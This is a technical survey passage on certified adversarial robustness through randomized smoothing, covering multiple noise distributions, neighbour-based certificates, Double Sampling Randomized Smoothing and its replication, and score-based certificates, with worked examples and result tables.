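### From measurements to a certificate

The method first runs the base classifier on samples from each noise distribution $q_i$ to estimate the winning label's probability $P_i$. It then fixes an attack length ε and searches for weights $k_i$ such that the worst-case region given by the generalized Neyman–Pearson lemma has probability $P_i$ under each $q_i$. The certificate is this region's probability under the shifted noise. If it is above 1/2, the attack length is safe and a larger one can be tried. When all the noise distributions are spherically symmetric and centred on the input, checking one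 attack direction is enough, because every direction gives the same result.

With two Gaussians, σ for smoothing and τ for information, the worst region consists of the points for which

$$s \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{\epsilon}\,\log\!\left[k_1 + k_2\left(\frac{\sigma}{\tau}\right)^{d} \exp\!\left(\frac{\|z-x\|^2}{2}\Big(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}-\frac{1}{\tau^2}\Big)\right)\right],$$

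where $s$ is again the position along the attack direction. With $k_2$ = 0 this is the usual flat boundary, and otherwise the boundary can curve. At distances where the bracket is zero or negative, the region contains no points at all.

Ettedgui and colleagues show that the weights still give a valid lower bound if the region's probabilities fall slightly below the measured ones. But their version of the lemma allows only positive weights, which can weaken the certificate. In the four-cell example, the best weights are −1 and 2, and they guarantee 0.7 after the attack. Positive weights guarantee only 0.6, because the proof then has to cover every classifier whose probabilities are at least as high as the measured ones, not just those that match them.

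Zhang, Ye and colleagues' method of attaching a price to each requirement avoids both problems. For several noises, it gives the bound

$$\sum_i k_i P_i - \int \max\!\Big(0,\; \sum_i k_i\, q_i(z) - \mu_Y(z)\Big)\,dz,$$

which is valid for any weights, positive or negative. Finding the best weights means maximizing a concave function, so a search can't get stuck at a local peak, and stopping early gives a smaller certificate but not a false one.

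### A grid of noises approaches the perfect certificate

Ettedgui and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that, when the smoothing noise is uniform over a cube, enough information noises can make the underestimation gap arbitrarily small for any classifier. For any tolerance ξ, some finite family of noises gives a certificate within ξ of the perfect one.

The proof divides the space that the smoothing noise could reach after an attack into small cells and uses uniform noise on each cell, rather than noise centred on the input. If the winning label has probability 1 in a cell, the whole cell belongs to that label's decision region, apart from a set with zero volume. The proof counts only these cells as part of the region. As the cells shrink, the counted volume approaches the region's true volume, just as the total area of thin rectangles approaches the area under a curve.

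Suppose a one-dimensional input is at 0 and the smoothing noise is uniform from −1 to 1. The base classifier returns the winning label everywhere except between 0.10 and 0.45, so $p_A$ is 0.825. An attack of size 0.8 in either direction cannot lower $p_A$, because the shifted noise covers at most the same losing stretch. The probability-only certificate is 0.425, which is too small to cover this attack. The counting rule in the proof gives much better values.

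| Cell width | Number of noises | Guaranteed probability after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 18 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 36 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 72 | 0.825 |

The rule is wasteful because it discards a cell even if only a quarter of it is losing. The smoothing noise is uniform, so if it covers a whole cell after the attack, only the share of winning points in that cell matters, not their positions. With the measured shares, the 18 widest cells are already enough to certify 0.825. Uncertainty remains only in cells that the edge of the shifted noise cuts through. This argument also shows that the theorem holds for every base classifier, whereas the printed proof requires a decision boundary with zero volume.

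The grid reconstructs the base classifier, whereas Mohapatra and colleagues' theorem on derivatives reconstructs only the Gaussian-smoothed classifier. The same grid measurements could therefore work for other kinds of smoothing.

The number of noise distributions needed grows exponentially with the number of pixel values, $d$. If the noise extends $r$ from the input along each axis, the attack has size $\epsilon$ and the grid cells have width $1/n$, the grid needs about $(2n(r+\epsilon))^d$ distributions. Ettedgui and colleagues give two different counts in their proof, both exponential in $d$. For a CIFAR-10 image, dividing each axis into two cells takes $2^{3072}$ distributions, a number with 925 digits. Even the 7 by 7 digit images that Levine and colleagues used would need about 560 trillion.

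The theorem also assumes exact probabilities, but no finite sample can show that a probability is exactly 1. With very small cells, measuring the class probability under one noise distribution amounts to looking up the label at one point. The theorem is best read as showing that labels alone can close the gap in principle, but it doesn't suggest a practical way to do so.

### When the shape is known in advance

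If we know what kind of boundary a classifier has, a few measurements may determine it completely. Ettedgui and colleagues prove this for the conical boundaries in their theorem on the underestimation gap. If the losing region is a cone with its tip at the input, two concentric uniform noises identify its angle (Proposition 2). Since the angle is the only unknown, one can then calculate the perfect certificate for any smoothing noise.

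The proof compares how much of the cone lies between two balls of different radii. This volume increases with the cone's angle, so it determines the angle. The noises don't determine the cone's direction, but the certificate for ℓ2 attacks doesn't need it. When the tip is at the input, one noise is enough, because the cone takes up the same share of a ball of any radius. More noises are useful when the tip is at an unknown distance. For that case, Ettedgui and colleagues propose enlarging the noise until losing labels first appear, which gives the distance, and then using two more noises to find the angle.

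Sampling makes this hard in high dimensions. At $d$ = 3,072, a cone with a half-angle of 80 degrees contains fewer than one in $10^{21}$ of the noisy copies, so in practice nobody would observe a losing label. With 100,000 copies, the half-angle must be at least about 86 degrees for more than a few to fall inside the cone.

The proposition holds only if the boundary is a cone, which the measurements can't confirm. Suppose the smoothing noise is uniform over a ball of radius 1, the information noises have radii 1 and 2, and the base classifier has an 80-degree losing cone. Suppose we then add a thin losing shell between distances 1 and 1.1. The winning label's probability doesn't change under the smaller noise, and it changes by less than $10^{-797}$ under the larger one. A calculation that assumes a cone would still guarantee the winning label a probability above 99.99% after an attack of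 size 0.1. But that attack moves 99.4% of the noise into the shell, which leaves the winning label with at most 0.6%.

Ettedgui and colleagues suggest, without a theorem, that concentric noises might also map the folds in a ReLU network's boundary, which consists of flat pieces. A trained network's boundary can have very many pieces, and concentric noises only measure the share of each sphere that lies in the decision region, so it isn't clear that a few noises would be enough.

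### The cost of finding the worst region

Ettedgui and colleagues list three obstacles to computing a certificate from several noise distributions. The integrals are over thousands of dimensions, fitting the weights is a hard optimization problem, and the intermediate numbers can be too large or too small for a computer to represent. For example, they note that a ball of radius 1 in 784 dimensions has a volume of about $e^{-1504}$. Working with logarithms or ratios of volumes avoids most of these numerical problems.

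If the information noises are Gaussian and the smoothing noise is spherically symmetric, the integrals become much simpler, because whether a point belongs to the worst region depends only on its position along the attack direction and its distance from that axis. Theorem 3 uses this to replace sampling in $d$ dimensions with sampling in two. The position has a normal distribution, and the distance has a chi distribution, which is the distribution of the length of a Gaussian vector. The chi distribution should have $d-1$ degrees of freedom, one for each remaining direction. The proof uses this value, but the theorem's statement gives $d-2$. Because the densities are known, the model needs to be run only to measure the $P_i$.

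Uniform information noises make the weights easier to find. A uniform density is constant inside its ball and zero outside, so only the pieces of space included in the worst region matter, not the exact weights. Proposition 3 limits the number of possible regions to $2^n$ for $n$ noises. Ettedgui and colleagues don't give a proof, but concentric balls divide the space into a central ball and $n-1$ shells, and each of these $n$ pieces is either in the region or out of it, which gives $2^n$ possibilities.

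Searching only among whole pieces can give a useless certificate, though. In the toy example with five positions and $p_A$ = 0.8, a shift of 1 leaves an overlap of four positions. A region that includes the whole overlap has probability 1 before the attack, which is too high, and a region that excludes it has probability 0 after the attack. Getting the correct bound of 0.6 requires including only part of the overlap.

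If we allow parts of pieces, concentric uniform noises require no search. Subtracting the measurements gives the volume of winning points in each shell. In the worst case, as many of these points as possible lie where the shifted smoothing noise doesn't reach, and the certificate adds up the rest.

### What researchers have implemented

*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* contains no certified radii computed from several noise distributions. Ettedgui and colleagues write that much work remains before anyone can use the framework, mainly because of the weights. They suggest using looser approximations of the worst region that are easier to compute, and training base classifiers to have strongly curved decision boundaries, where extra measurements would help most.

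Published implementations seem to use no more than one extra noise distribution. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, from the same year, computes such certificates and has public code. *[Re] Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2023) tried to reproduce its results, and *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing* (2024) applied the method to other noise families on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

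One likely reason is the amount of computation that sampling takes. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that Cohen and colleagues' procedure would take more than 1,500 GPU-hours for 50,000 ImageNet images. Sampling from ten noise distributions to the same precision would take about ten times as long.

### Using certificates at nearby inputs

Information noise can also be ordinary smoothing noise centred on a different input. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2022), in *Double Bubble, Toil and Trouble*, use certificates at nearby inputs to enlarge the one at $x_1$. If a neighbour $x_2$ has the same label and a certified radius of $r_2$, no point in the ball around $x_2$ can have a different label. If $x_1$ is inside that ball, its own radius is at least

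$$r' = r_2 - \|x_2 - x_1\|.$$

Cullen and colleagues search for the neighbour with the largest $r'$ by moving $x_2$ step by step along an estimated gradient. One variant adds another ball on the opposite side of $x_1$ to cover the part of the first ball's surface that is closest to $x_1$. Another variant uses the fact that an attacker must keep pixel values between 0 and 1.

On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the best variants increased the certified radius for more than 80% of images. The average increase was about 5% at σ = 0.5 and larger with more noise. On CIFAR-10 networks trained with MACER, a method that enlarges certified radii during training, the share of images certified at a given radius rose by about 4 percentage points. On MNIST's handwritten digits, the radius did not improve for most images when σ was below 0.5.

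These gains are hard to reconcile with the slope limit that Salman and colleagues proved, which says the certified radius can't grow by more than the distance moved. A neighbour at distance 0.1 therefore has a radius of at most $r_1 + 0.1$, and subtracting the distance leaves at most $r_1$. The same holds for the formula Cullen and colleagues use, which includes the runner-up's probability. So with exact probabilities, one neighbouring ball can never enlarge the certificate, and neither can two equally large balls at equal distances from $x_1$ on opposite sides.

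Sampling probably explains part of the improvement. Cullen and colleagues used 1,000 noisy copies per certificate on Tiny-ImageNet, so each lower bound on the probability is well below the true value. Their search computes a new certificate at every step and keeps the largest, which favours samples that happen to give a high bound. They describe no correction for this repeated testing. If each of 100 independent certificates has a 0.1% chance of being too large, the chance that at least one is too large is almost 10%.

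The search also needs many more model runs. The fastest single-ball version took 1.13 seconds per Tiny-ImageNet image, compared with 0.12 for the ordinary certificate. Using that time to test more noisy copies of the original input could help just as much. If the model assigns 800 of 1,000 copies to the same class at σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.35 at an error rate of 0.1%. With 8,000 of 10,000, the radius is 0.40, an increase of 14% without testing any neighbours.

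The pixel-range variant is sound in principle, because an off-centre ball can extend beyond the range on the side closest to $x_1$. However, the published formula takes the largest value over all the pixels whose limits the ball reaches, even when the closest point on the ball's surface is inside the range. For example, suppose an image has two pixel values, (0.45, 0.4), and a neighbour at (0.55, 0.4) has a certified radius of 0.45. The formula gives a radius of 0.41, but the legal image (0.09, 0.4) is only 0.36 away and lies outside the neighbour's ball, so it could have a different label. The correct radius from this ball is 0.35.

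In principle, neighbouring certificates could together cover the smoothed classifier's whole region for the winning label, because every input where that label has a majority has its own ball. Cullen and colleagues stop at two neighbours because improving the certificate further would require covering the entire rim where the two balls' surfaces meet, and the number of balls needed grows exponentially with the number of pixel values.

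## Adding one well-chosen noise distribution

*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* introduces DSRS, which uses a single information noise alongside the smoothing noise. Because the worst region has to match only two measurements, a computer can find it in seconds. DSRS certifies larger radii than the ordinary method for the same smoothed classifier, but so far only with an unusual kind of smoothing noise. That kind of noise tends to give smaller radii under the ordinary method.

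### The worst region for two measurements

DSRS tests half of the noisy copies with the smoothing noise and half with the information noise, which gives the winning label's probability under each. Call these $p_A$ and $q_A$. Let $\mu_X$ and $\mu_Y$ again be the densities of the smoothing noise around the original and the shifted input, and $q$ the density of the information noise around the original. If $f(z)$ is 1 where the base classifier returns the winning label and 0 elsewhere, the certificate for one attack is

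$$\min_{0\le f\le 1}\int f\,\mu_Y\,dz \quad\text{subject to}\quad \int f\,\mu_X\,dz = p_A,\quad \int f\,q\,dz = q_A.$$

By the generalized Neyman–Pearson lemma, the worst region consists of the points where

$$\mu_Y(z) \le \lambda_1\,\mu_X(z) + \lambda_2\,q(z).$$

The dual problem replaces the minimization over all possible regions with a search for two numbers, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, that reproduce both measurements. Theorem 3 proves that the dual has the same optimum as the original problem, so solving the dual is enough.

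The search is easiest when the information noise is a truncated copy of the smoothing noise, which leaves out every vector longer than some length $T$. If a smoothing noise vector has length at most $T$ with probability $m$, then $q$ equals $\mu_X/m$ inside the ball of radius $T$ and zero outside. The two measurements split the winning probability $p_A$ into $m\,q_A$ from inside the ball and $p_A - m\,q_A$ from outside. Each part is a separate knapsack problem, with threshold $\lambda_1 + \lambda_2/m$ inside the ball and $\lambda_1$ outside.

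In the four-cell example, suppose the truncated noise reaches only cells 2 and 3, and every copy there gets the winning label. Both cells must then belong to the winning region, and together they have probability 0.5 after the attack. The remaining 0.3 of $p_A$ must lie in cells 1 and 4. In the worst case, all of it is in cell 1, where the attack reduces it to a quarter, 0.075. The certificate rises from 0.45 to 0.575, which is enough to certify robustness to the attack.

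Discarding noisy copies can invalidate an ordinary certificate, but truncation is safe here because DSRS uses the truncated noise only around the original input.

### Noise vectors of very different lengths

Standard Gaussian smoothing noise is a poor match for this method. A second measurement can distinguish points by their distance from the input, but in high dimensions Gaussian noise vectors have nearly the same length. With σ = 1 and the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, 80% have lengths between 54.5 and 56.3.

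DSRS therefore uses generalized Gaussian noise, which Zhang, Ye and colleagues had proposed in 2020. Its density is proportional to

$$\|\varepsilon\|^{-2k}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\varepsilon\|^2}{2\sigma'^2}\right), \qquad \sigma' = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{d}{d-2k}}.$$

The first factor gives more weight to short vectors, and the larger width $\sigma'$ keeps the average squared length at $d\sigma^2$. Setting $k = 0$ gives the standard Gaussian. As $k$ approaches $d/2$, the lengths spread out, because the squared length follows a chi-squared distribution with only $d-2k$ degrees of freedom, scaled up to the same average. The CIFAR-10 experiments use $d-2k = 12$, and at $\sigma = 1$ the middle 80% of the vectors have lengths from 40 to 69.

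### From samples to a radius

An outer search finds the largest attack length that the certificate covers. Sampling gives only an interval for each of $p_A$ and $q_A$, so for each length it tries, the search selects a value from each interval and then finds the two thresholds.

With a total of 100,000 model runs and a 0.1% error rate, DSRS uses 50,000 runs and a 0.05% error rate for each of the two intervals. The certificate has to hold for every pair of values from these intervals. The two lower ends may not be the worst pair, because a weight can be negative.

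To avoid searching over all pairs of $p_A$ and $q_A$, DSRS starts with the lower end of the interval for $p_A$ and calculates $q_A$ for the ordinary worst region at that value. If this $q_A$ lies inside its measured interval, the region is still a candidate and the information noise has added nothing. If it lies above the interval, the upper end is the worst choice of $q_A$. If it lies below, the real classifier predicts class $A$ more often under the information noise than it would with the ordinary worst region. DSRS then uses the lower end for $q_A$ and checks in the same way whether a higher $p_A$ would be worse. The proof relies on the minimum being a convex function of the two probabilities.

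For truncated noise, one binary search finds the threshold inside the ball, and a second then finds the threshold outside it. If the information noise is instead a narrower version of the smoothing noise, both weights matter at every distance, so the method has to search for them jointly. In both cases, a beta distribution gives the share of the sphere at each distance from the input that lies in the worst region, so the method only has to integrate over distance. (The statement of Theorem 5 multiplies $\lambda_2$ by $m$ instead of $1/m$, but its proof uses the correct factor.) The code allows for an integration error of $1.5\times10^{-8}$ and rounds every search towards a smaller certificate.

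All of this takes about 3 seconds per ImageNet photograph, on top of about 200 seconds to run the model. The smaller datasets take 5 to 11 seconds.

The truncation length $T$ depends on the image. A rule fitted to 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images sets $T$ so that half of the smoothing vectors are shorter than $T$, or more than half if $p_A$ is above about 0.976. A more elaborate gradient-based search did about equally well.

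When all of the first 50,000 copies get the winning label, sampling more copies under the smoothing noise helps more than adding a second kind of noise. In that case the ImageNet experiments fall back on the ordinary certificate and use the remaining runs to estimate $p_A$. The justification given for this rule bounds only the fallback branch's error, so the combined error rate could be somewhat above 0.1%. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments don't use the fallback.

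### One extra noise can be enough in principle

Theorem 1 states that for two classes, a single information noise can give the perfect certificate. This noise has to cover exactly the decision region of one label. If the region belongs to the winning label, $q_A$ is 1, so the label wins everywhere the noise covers. The smoothing noise gives that region a probability of exactly $p_A$, so the label can't win anywhere else. Only the real base classifier fits both measurements. With $C$ classes, the same argument needs $C-1$ information noises.

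Theorem 1 needs only one noise distribution, while Ettedgui and colleagues' grid needs exponentially many, because the chosen distribution already contains all the information about the region. One could sample from this distribution without a description of the region, by running the base classifier on ordinary noisy copies of the input and keeping those it places in the region. But the search for the worst region needs the density $q$ at every point, and calculating $q$ would require that description.

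A simple noise distribution matches some shapes exactly. In the running example, noise truncated at $T$ = 56 covers exactly the ball, so exact measurements would certify the full true radius of 8.15.

### A radius that grows with the square root of the dimension

Theorem 2 replaces the exact match with an assumption called concentration. The base classifier must return the winning label throughout a ball around the input, apart from a set of zero volume. The radius $T$ of this ball is such that standard Gaussian noise falls inside it with some fixed probability $P_{\text{con}}$. The theorem makes no assumption about the labels outside. If the smoothing noise is generalized Gaussian with $d/2-15 \le k < d/2$ and the information noise is the same noise truncated at $T$, then for large enough $d$ the certified radius satisfies

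$$R \ge 0.02\,\sigma\sqrt{d}.$$

The proof uses the fact that the squared length of the generalized noise is skewed, with a median below its average. The average is $d\sigma^2$, and in high dimensions the ball's squared radius $T^2$ is close to it. With the ImageNet setting of $d-2k = 8$, the median is about 8% below the average, so a typical noise vector ends well inside the ball. An attack of length $\rho$ adds $\rho^2$ to the squared distance from the ball's centre. The label keeps its majority as long as $\rho^2$ is smaller than the gap between $T^2$ and the median, and this gap grows in proportion to $d$.

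The constant 0.02 is very conservative. For $d-2k = 8$, the same argument gives about 0.29 in high dimensions. The proof also uses crude inequalities that require $d$ to be at least 25,000, a condition that ImageNet photographs meet but CIFAR-10 images do not.

Standard Gaussian noise lacks this skew, so even the true radius of such a ball grows only as $d^{1/4}$. Theorem 6 covers base classifiers whose winning region is exactly the ball. It shows that if $k$ stays fixed as the dimension grows, then for any constant $c$, an attack of length $c\sqrt{d}$ eventually changes the smoothed classifier's prediction, so no certificate can guarantee robustness to it. The result doesn't extend to every region, since a classifier that always returns the same label has an infinite radius under any noise.

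The next table compares the two kinds of smoothing noise at σ = 1 for a ball that contains 80% of the standard Gaussian noise. The generalized noise uses the experiments' settings, $d-2k$ = 12 for CIFAR-10 and 8 for ImageNet.

| Image size | Smoothing noise | $p_A$ | True radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | standard | 0.80 | 8.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | generalized | 0.57 | 15.3 |
| ImageNet | standard | 0.80 | 21.5 |
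| ImageNet | generalized | 0.57 | 113 |

With generalized noise, the class probability is lower because many noise vectors are now long enough to leave the ball, but the true radius is larger. The ordinary certificate for the generalized noise, computed from $p_A$ alone, would be less than 0.2.

These regions are also extreme. At σ = 0.5, the ball in Theorem 2 has a radius of about 194 for an ImageNet photograph. Two images made of unrelated random pixel values are usually only about 158 apart, so a ball that size around a photograph almost certainly contains photographs of other classes. A useful classifier has to give those photographs different labels, and the regions around them have positive volume, so the assumption can't hold exactly.

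It may nearly hold, however. "Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing" reports a test of a network that Salman and colleagues had trained on ImageNet with standard Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5. The test used the 89 images, out of 100, that the network classified correctly without noise, and tried 1,000 random directions at each of many distances. For most images, the network was almost always right up to some distance and almost always wrong beyond it. Random directions practically never lead to another photograph, so the exceptions inside the ball are far too rare for such a test to find. They may be rare enough to barely affect an exact certificate.

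### How sampling removes the growth

Theorem 2 applies only when $q_A$ is exactly 1. Even if all 50,000 information copies get the winning label, the lower bound on $q_A$ is only 0.99985, so about one copy in 6,600 could still get another label. In the worst case, all of those copies lie on the side of the input that the attacker moves towards.

For the ball of radius 56 and standard Gaussian noise, this reduces the certified radius from 8.15 to about 3.2, which is still almost four times the ordinary certificate of 0.84. Ten times as many runs would raise the certified radius only to about 3.8.

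The same reasoning limits the radius DSRS can certify, whatever the dimension. Suppose the losing label occupies everything beyond a flat boundary at distance 3.61σ. Noise truncated near $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ crosses this boundary no more than once in 6,600 copies, so 50,000 winning copies can't rule the boundary out. An attack longer than 3.61σ could cross it, so DSRS can't certify a larger radius from those copies. The certified radius therefore can't keep growing with $\sqrt{d}$ when the number of runs is fixed. Theorem 2 gives a radius of at least 7.8σ for an ImageNet photograph, but establishing it from samples would take more than $10^{15}$ noisy copies.

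*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (DSRS) reports the same effect in simulations with σ = 1, $P_{\text{con}}$ = 0.5 and $p_A$ = 0.6. Sampling error quickly suppressed the growth, but DSRS still certified more than the ordinary method and benefited more from additional runs.

Another simulation assumed exact knowledge but allowed a share $\exp(-d^{\alpha})$ of exceptions inside the ball, with α between 0.1 and 0.5. The certified radius still grew with $d$, and the developers fitted the growth as $d^{\alpha/1.18}$. This fit can't hold in very high dimensions, because a flat boundary at a distance of about $\sigma\sqrt{2}\,d^{\alpha/2}$ produces no more than the allowed share of exceptions, so the radius can't grow faster than $d^{\alpha/2}$. Growth as fast as $\sqrt{d}$ requires the share of exceptions to shrink exponentially in $d$.

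### Results with 100,000 runs

The main experiments compare DSRS with the ordinary certificate on the same smoothed classifiers, using 100,000 runs per image for each method and 1,000 test images per dataset. The smoothing noise is always generalized Gaussian. The information noise is truncated for ImageNet. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, it is a generalized Gaussian with the same $k$ but a 20% smaller σ, which worked better on those datasets, probably because the networks' accuracy falls less sharply with distance.

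The networks come from three training methods. Gaussian augmentation trains on noisy images. Consistency training also rewards the network for giving similar answers on different noisy copies, and SmoothMix trains on images blended with adversarial versions of themselves. The table shows certified accuracy at radius 2.0, with the ordinary certificate first and DSRS second. Each entry uses the best of three noise levels.

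| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 25.5% → 34.1% | 4.1% → 6.4% | 13.7% → 18.7% |
| Consistency | 35.6% → 41.9% | 13.8% → 15.3% | 19.1% → 22.6% |
| SmoothMix | 40.2% → 46.2% | 13.9% → 16.1% | 10.1% → 12.1% |

At small radii the two methods differ much less. For example, on MNIST with Gaussian augmentation, certified accuracy at radius 0.25 is 97.9% with both methods. The average certified radius (ACR) at σ = 1 rises by between 3.6% and 10.8%. The largest increase is on ImageNet with Gaussian augmentation, from 0.677 to 0.750.

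These gains are modest compared with those in an earlier test in the same paper, where DSRS roughly doubled the certified radius. That test used generalized noise to smooth the network from Salman and colleagues, which had been trained with standard Gaussian noise. The networks in the table were trained with generalized noise. This made them more robust overall, but their accuracy no longer fell so sharply at one distance, so the second measurement improved the certificate less. The training methods all aim to improve the ordinary certificate, and the developers suggest that training aimed at DSRS could do better.

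Training networks on generalized noise with a large $k$ from the start gave poor results, so the developers began with a small $k$ and raised it gradually over the first 100 of 150 rounds on the smaller datasets.

The comparison in the table leaves out the strongest competitor, which is standard Gaussian smoothing with strong training and the ordinary certificate. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* acknowledges that its certified accuracy is similar to or slightly higher than that of DSRS with generalized noise.

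### Replication and the standard Gaussian

Gupta, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, repeated the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments three times with the original code. On a single V100 GPU, certification took more than 10 hours for MNIST and more than 25 for CIFAR-10, with some CIFAR-10 experiments taking over 65. They left out ImageNet because of these run times.

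They report that their CIFAR-10 results were within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. Most were, but SmoothMix with σ = 0.25 had a certified accuracy of 60.5% at radius 0.25, compared with 64.7% originally. Their main tables also compare the new DSRS results with ordinary certificates whose values exactly match the originally published ones, so those tables are a weak check on the difference between the two methods.

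Their additional experiments also used standard Gaussian noise and give a more useful comparison. The next table gives the ACR for CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5.

| Training | Standard noise, ordinary | Standard noise, DSRS | Generalized noise, ordinary | Generalized noise, DSRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0.435 | 0.467 |
| Consistency | 0.681 | 0.658 | 0.608 | 0.610 |
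| SmoothMix | 0.713 | 0.691 | 0.638 | 0.638 |

With standard noise, DSRS does slightly worse than the ordinary certificate in every row. Gupta and colleagues varied $k$ and found that the ordinary certificate does better from $k = 0$ up to about $d/2-15$, after which DSRS does better. They attribute this to the larger variance of the generalized noise. But $\sigma'$ is only a parameter in the formula, and the average squared length of the noise is the same for every $k$, while the spread of the lengths changes.

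For standard noise, the lengths also explain why the second measurement was useless. Their scripts paired smoothing noise of σ = 0.5 with information noise of σ = 0.4. In 3,072 dimensions, the smoothing noise vectors have lengths of about 27.7 and the information noise vectors about 22.2, and both typically vary by less than 0.4. An attack of length 1.5 typically changes a copy's distance from the original input by less than 0.1. The smoothed classifier's vote therefore never depends on the labels at distance 22, before or after the attack, so measuring them can't improve its certificate.

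DSRS is then equivalent to the ordinary certificate with half the runs and half the error rate. This shrinks the radius by about 1% when $p_A$ is 0.8 and by about 5% when the classifier assigns every noisy copy to the top class, where the maximum certifiable radius falls from 3.81σ to 3.61σ. The losses in the table, between 1.4% and 3.4%, are in that range.

With generalized noise, DSRS improves the ACR by 7% for Gaussian augmentation but hardly at all for the other two training methods. Certified accuracy still rises at most of the tested radii, for example from 31.6% to 34.2% at radius 1.0 for Consistency training. The lower ceiling probably cancels much of this gain in the ACR, because the better-trained networks have more images whose noisy copies are all classified correctly, and the CIFAR-10 experiments don't use the fallback rule.

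Standard noise with the ordinary certificate (the first column) gives the best results. It also beat generalized noise with DSRS when Gupta and colleagues tested networks that had first gone through adversarial training. Its ACR was 8% to 12% higher across all nine networks. For Gaussian augmentation, switching to generalized noise lowers ACR by 0.068, and DSRS recovers 0.032 of that. Much of the underestimation that DSRS corrects on real networks therefore seems to come from the generalized noise it uses for smoothing.

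More runs don't seem to change the result at practical scales. In the replication, the ACR from DSRS rose with the number of noisy copies up to about 10,000 and then stayed nearly constant.

### Changing the exponent

*Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing* replaces the squared length in the Gaussian exponent with the length raised to a power η, which gives a wider family of noise distributions. For the standard Gaussian, with $k = 0$, η makes almost no difference in high dimensions. For any of these exponents, the noise vectors all have nearly the same length, and the certified radius approaches the usual $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at radius 2.0 was 21.5% or 21.6% for every η from 1 to 8.

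For generalized noise, a smaller exponent η makes the lengths vary more. The study proves that under the concentration assumption, the bound of $0.02\sigma\sqrt{d}$ also holds for $\eta = 1, 1/2, 1/3, \ldots, 1/50$. Its calculations for most of the allowed values of $k$ show that the best provable constant increases as η falls.

Real networks showed the opposite pattern. The next table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, using DSRS with 100,000 runs on networks trained with Gaussian augmentation. The spread is the standard deviation of the noise length divided by its mean, calculated from the densities.

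| Smoothing noise | Spread of lengths | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized, η = 1 | 35% | 32.8% | 13.1% | 0.5% |
| Generalized, η = 2 (original DSRS) | 25% | 35.2% | 18.8% | 6.1% |
| Generalized, η = 4 | 19% | 36.4% | 20.2% | 9.2% |
| Generalized, η = 8 | 15% | 36.8% | 20.7% | 10.1% |
| Standard Gaussian | 0.2% | 38.0% | 21.5% | 11.4% |

The biggest improvement over the original DSRS noise was at radius 3.25, where η = 8 raised certified accuracy from 2.2% to 8.6%. But certified accuracy increases steadily as the lengths become more alike, and standard Gaussian noise does best at all three radii, even though the networks were trained on generalized noise with η = 2, which should have favoured that row.

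The advantage of DSRS over the ordinary certificate shrinks along the way. A wide spread of lengths leaves more to measure with the information noise, but it also includes long vectors that the network often misclassifies. The second effect is larger on these networks. The study concludes that standard Gaussian noise is probably the upper limit for this family.

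## Smoothing a model with known structure

DSRS and the other methods above treat the base classifier as a black box that returns one label per run. An engineer who has the model usually knows more. The model may compute scores as well as labels, its scores may change only at a limited rate, or it may be a decision tree. Each of these facts rules out some candidate classifiers.

### Averaging scores instead of counting votes

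Most networks give every label a score between 0 and 1 and return the label with the highest score. A majority vote over noisy copies of the input counts a score of 0.51 the same as 0.99. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) averages the scores over the copies instead. The smoothed model returns the label with the highest average, and that label cannot change as long as its average stays above 1/2.

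If only the average is known, the worst case is again a half-space, with a score of 1 on one side and 0 on the other. An average of 0.67 then certifies a radius of 0.44 at σ = 1. Kumar and colleagues get a larger radius by recording how the scores are distributed. They choose levels $s_1 < \dots < s_n$ and estimate the probability $p_j$ that a copy's score is at least $s_j$. The points that reach a given level form a region, and the Neyman–Pearson lemma applies to each region separately. With $s_0 = 0$, the average score after an attack of length $\rho$ is at least

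$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} (s_j - s_{j-1})\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_j) - \frac{\rho}{\sigma}\right).$$

The worst-case score is now a step function that decreases in the direction of the attack. Suppose 45% of the copies have a score of 1 and the rest have 0.4, so the average is 0.67. The bound is $0.4 + 0.6\,\Phi(-0.13 - \rho)$, which stays above 1/2 up to a radius of 0.84, almost twice the previous radius.

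Using the score distribution doesn't help a classifier that counts votes, because each vote is a score of 0 or 1 and $p_A$ fully determines the distribution. On Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, using the score distribution certified clearly more images than using the average score alone, but Kumar and colleagues did not compare it with the vote-based certificate.

Their motivating example shows why that matters. If every noisy copy scores 0.55, the average alone certifies a radius of 0.13σ, while the exact score distribution certifies an infinite radius. The ordinary certificate is also infinite, because every copy votes for the label and $p_A$ is therefore 1. With 100,000 copies, the votes certify 3.81σ and the score distribution only about 1.17σ. The distribution certifies less because its confidence band allows about 0.6% of copies to score lower, which matters a lot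 when the average is so close to 1/2. Score distributions are more useful for guaranteeing that the model's confidence stays above a chosen level, which a vote count can't do.

In 2020, Dvijotham and colleagues drew a similar distinction between "information-limited" certificates, which use only the probabilities of the top labels, and "full-information" certificates, which use the model's scores on the noisy copies. The full-information method treats an attack as a reweighting of the copies and finds the one that lowers the average score most, within a limit on how much the noise distribution can change. If the scores are votes, the result also depends only on $p_A$. Neither method uses the positions of the copies, so neither can distinguish a half-space from a slab or a ball.

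### A limit on how fast scores can change

A Lipschitz constant $L$ limits how steeply the score can change everywhere, including places that no noisy copy reaches. Averaging over noise cannot make the score steeper, so the smoothed score has the same limit. If $L$ is 0.2 and the smoothed score is 0.8, that score must fall by 0.3 to reach 1/2, so an attack must have length at least 1.5. With σ = 1, the bound for arbitrary models gives only 0.84.

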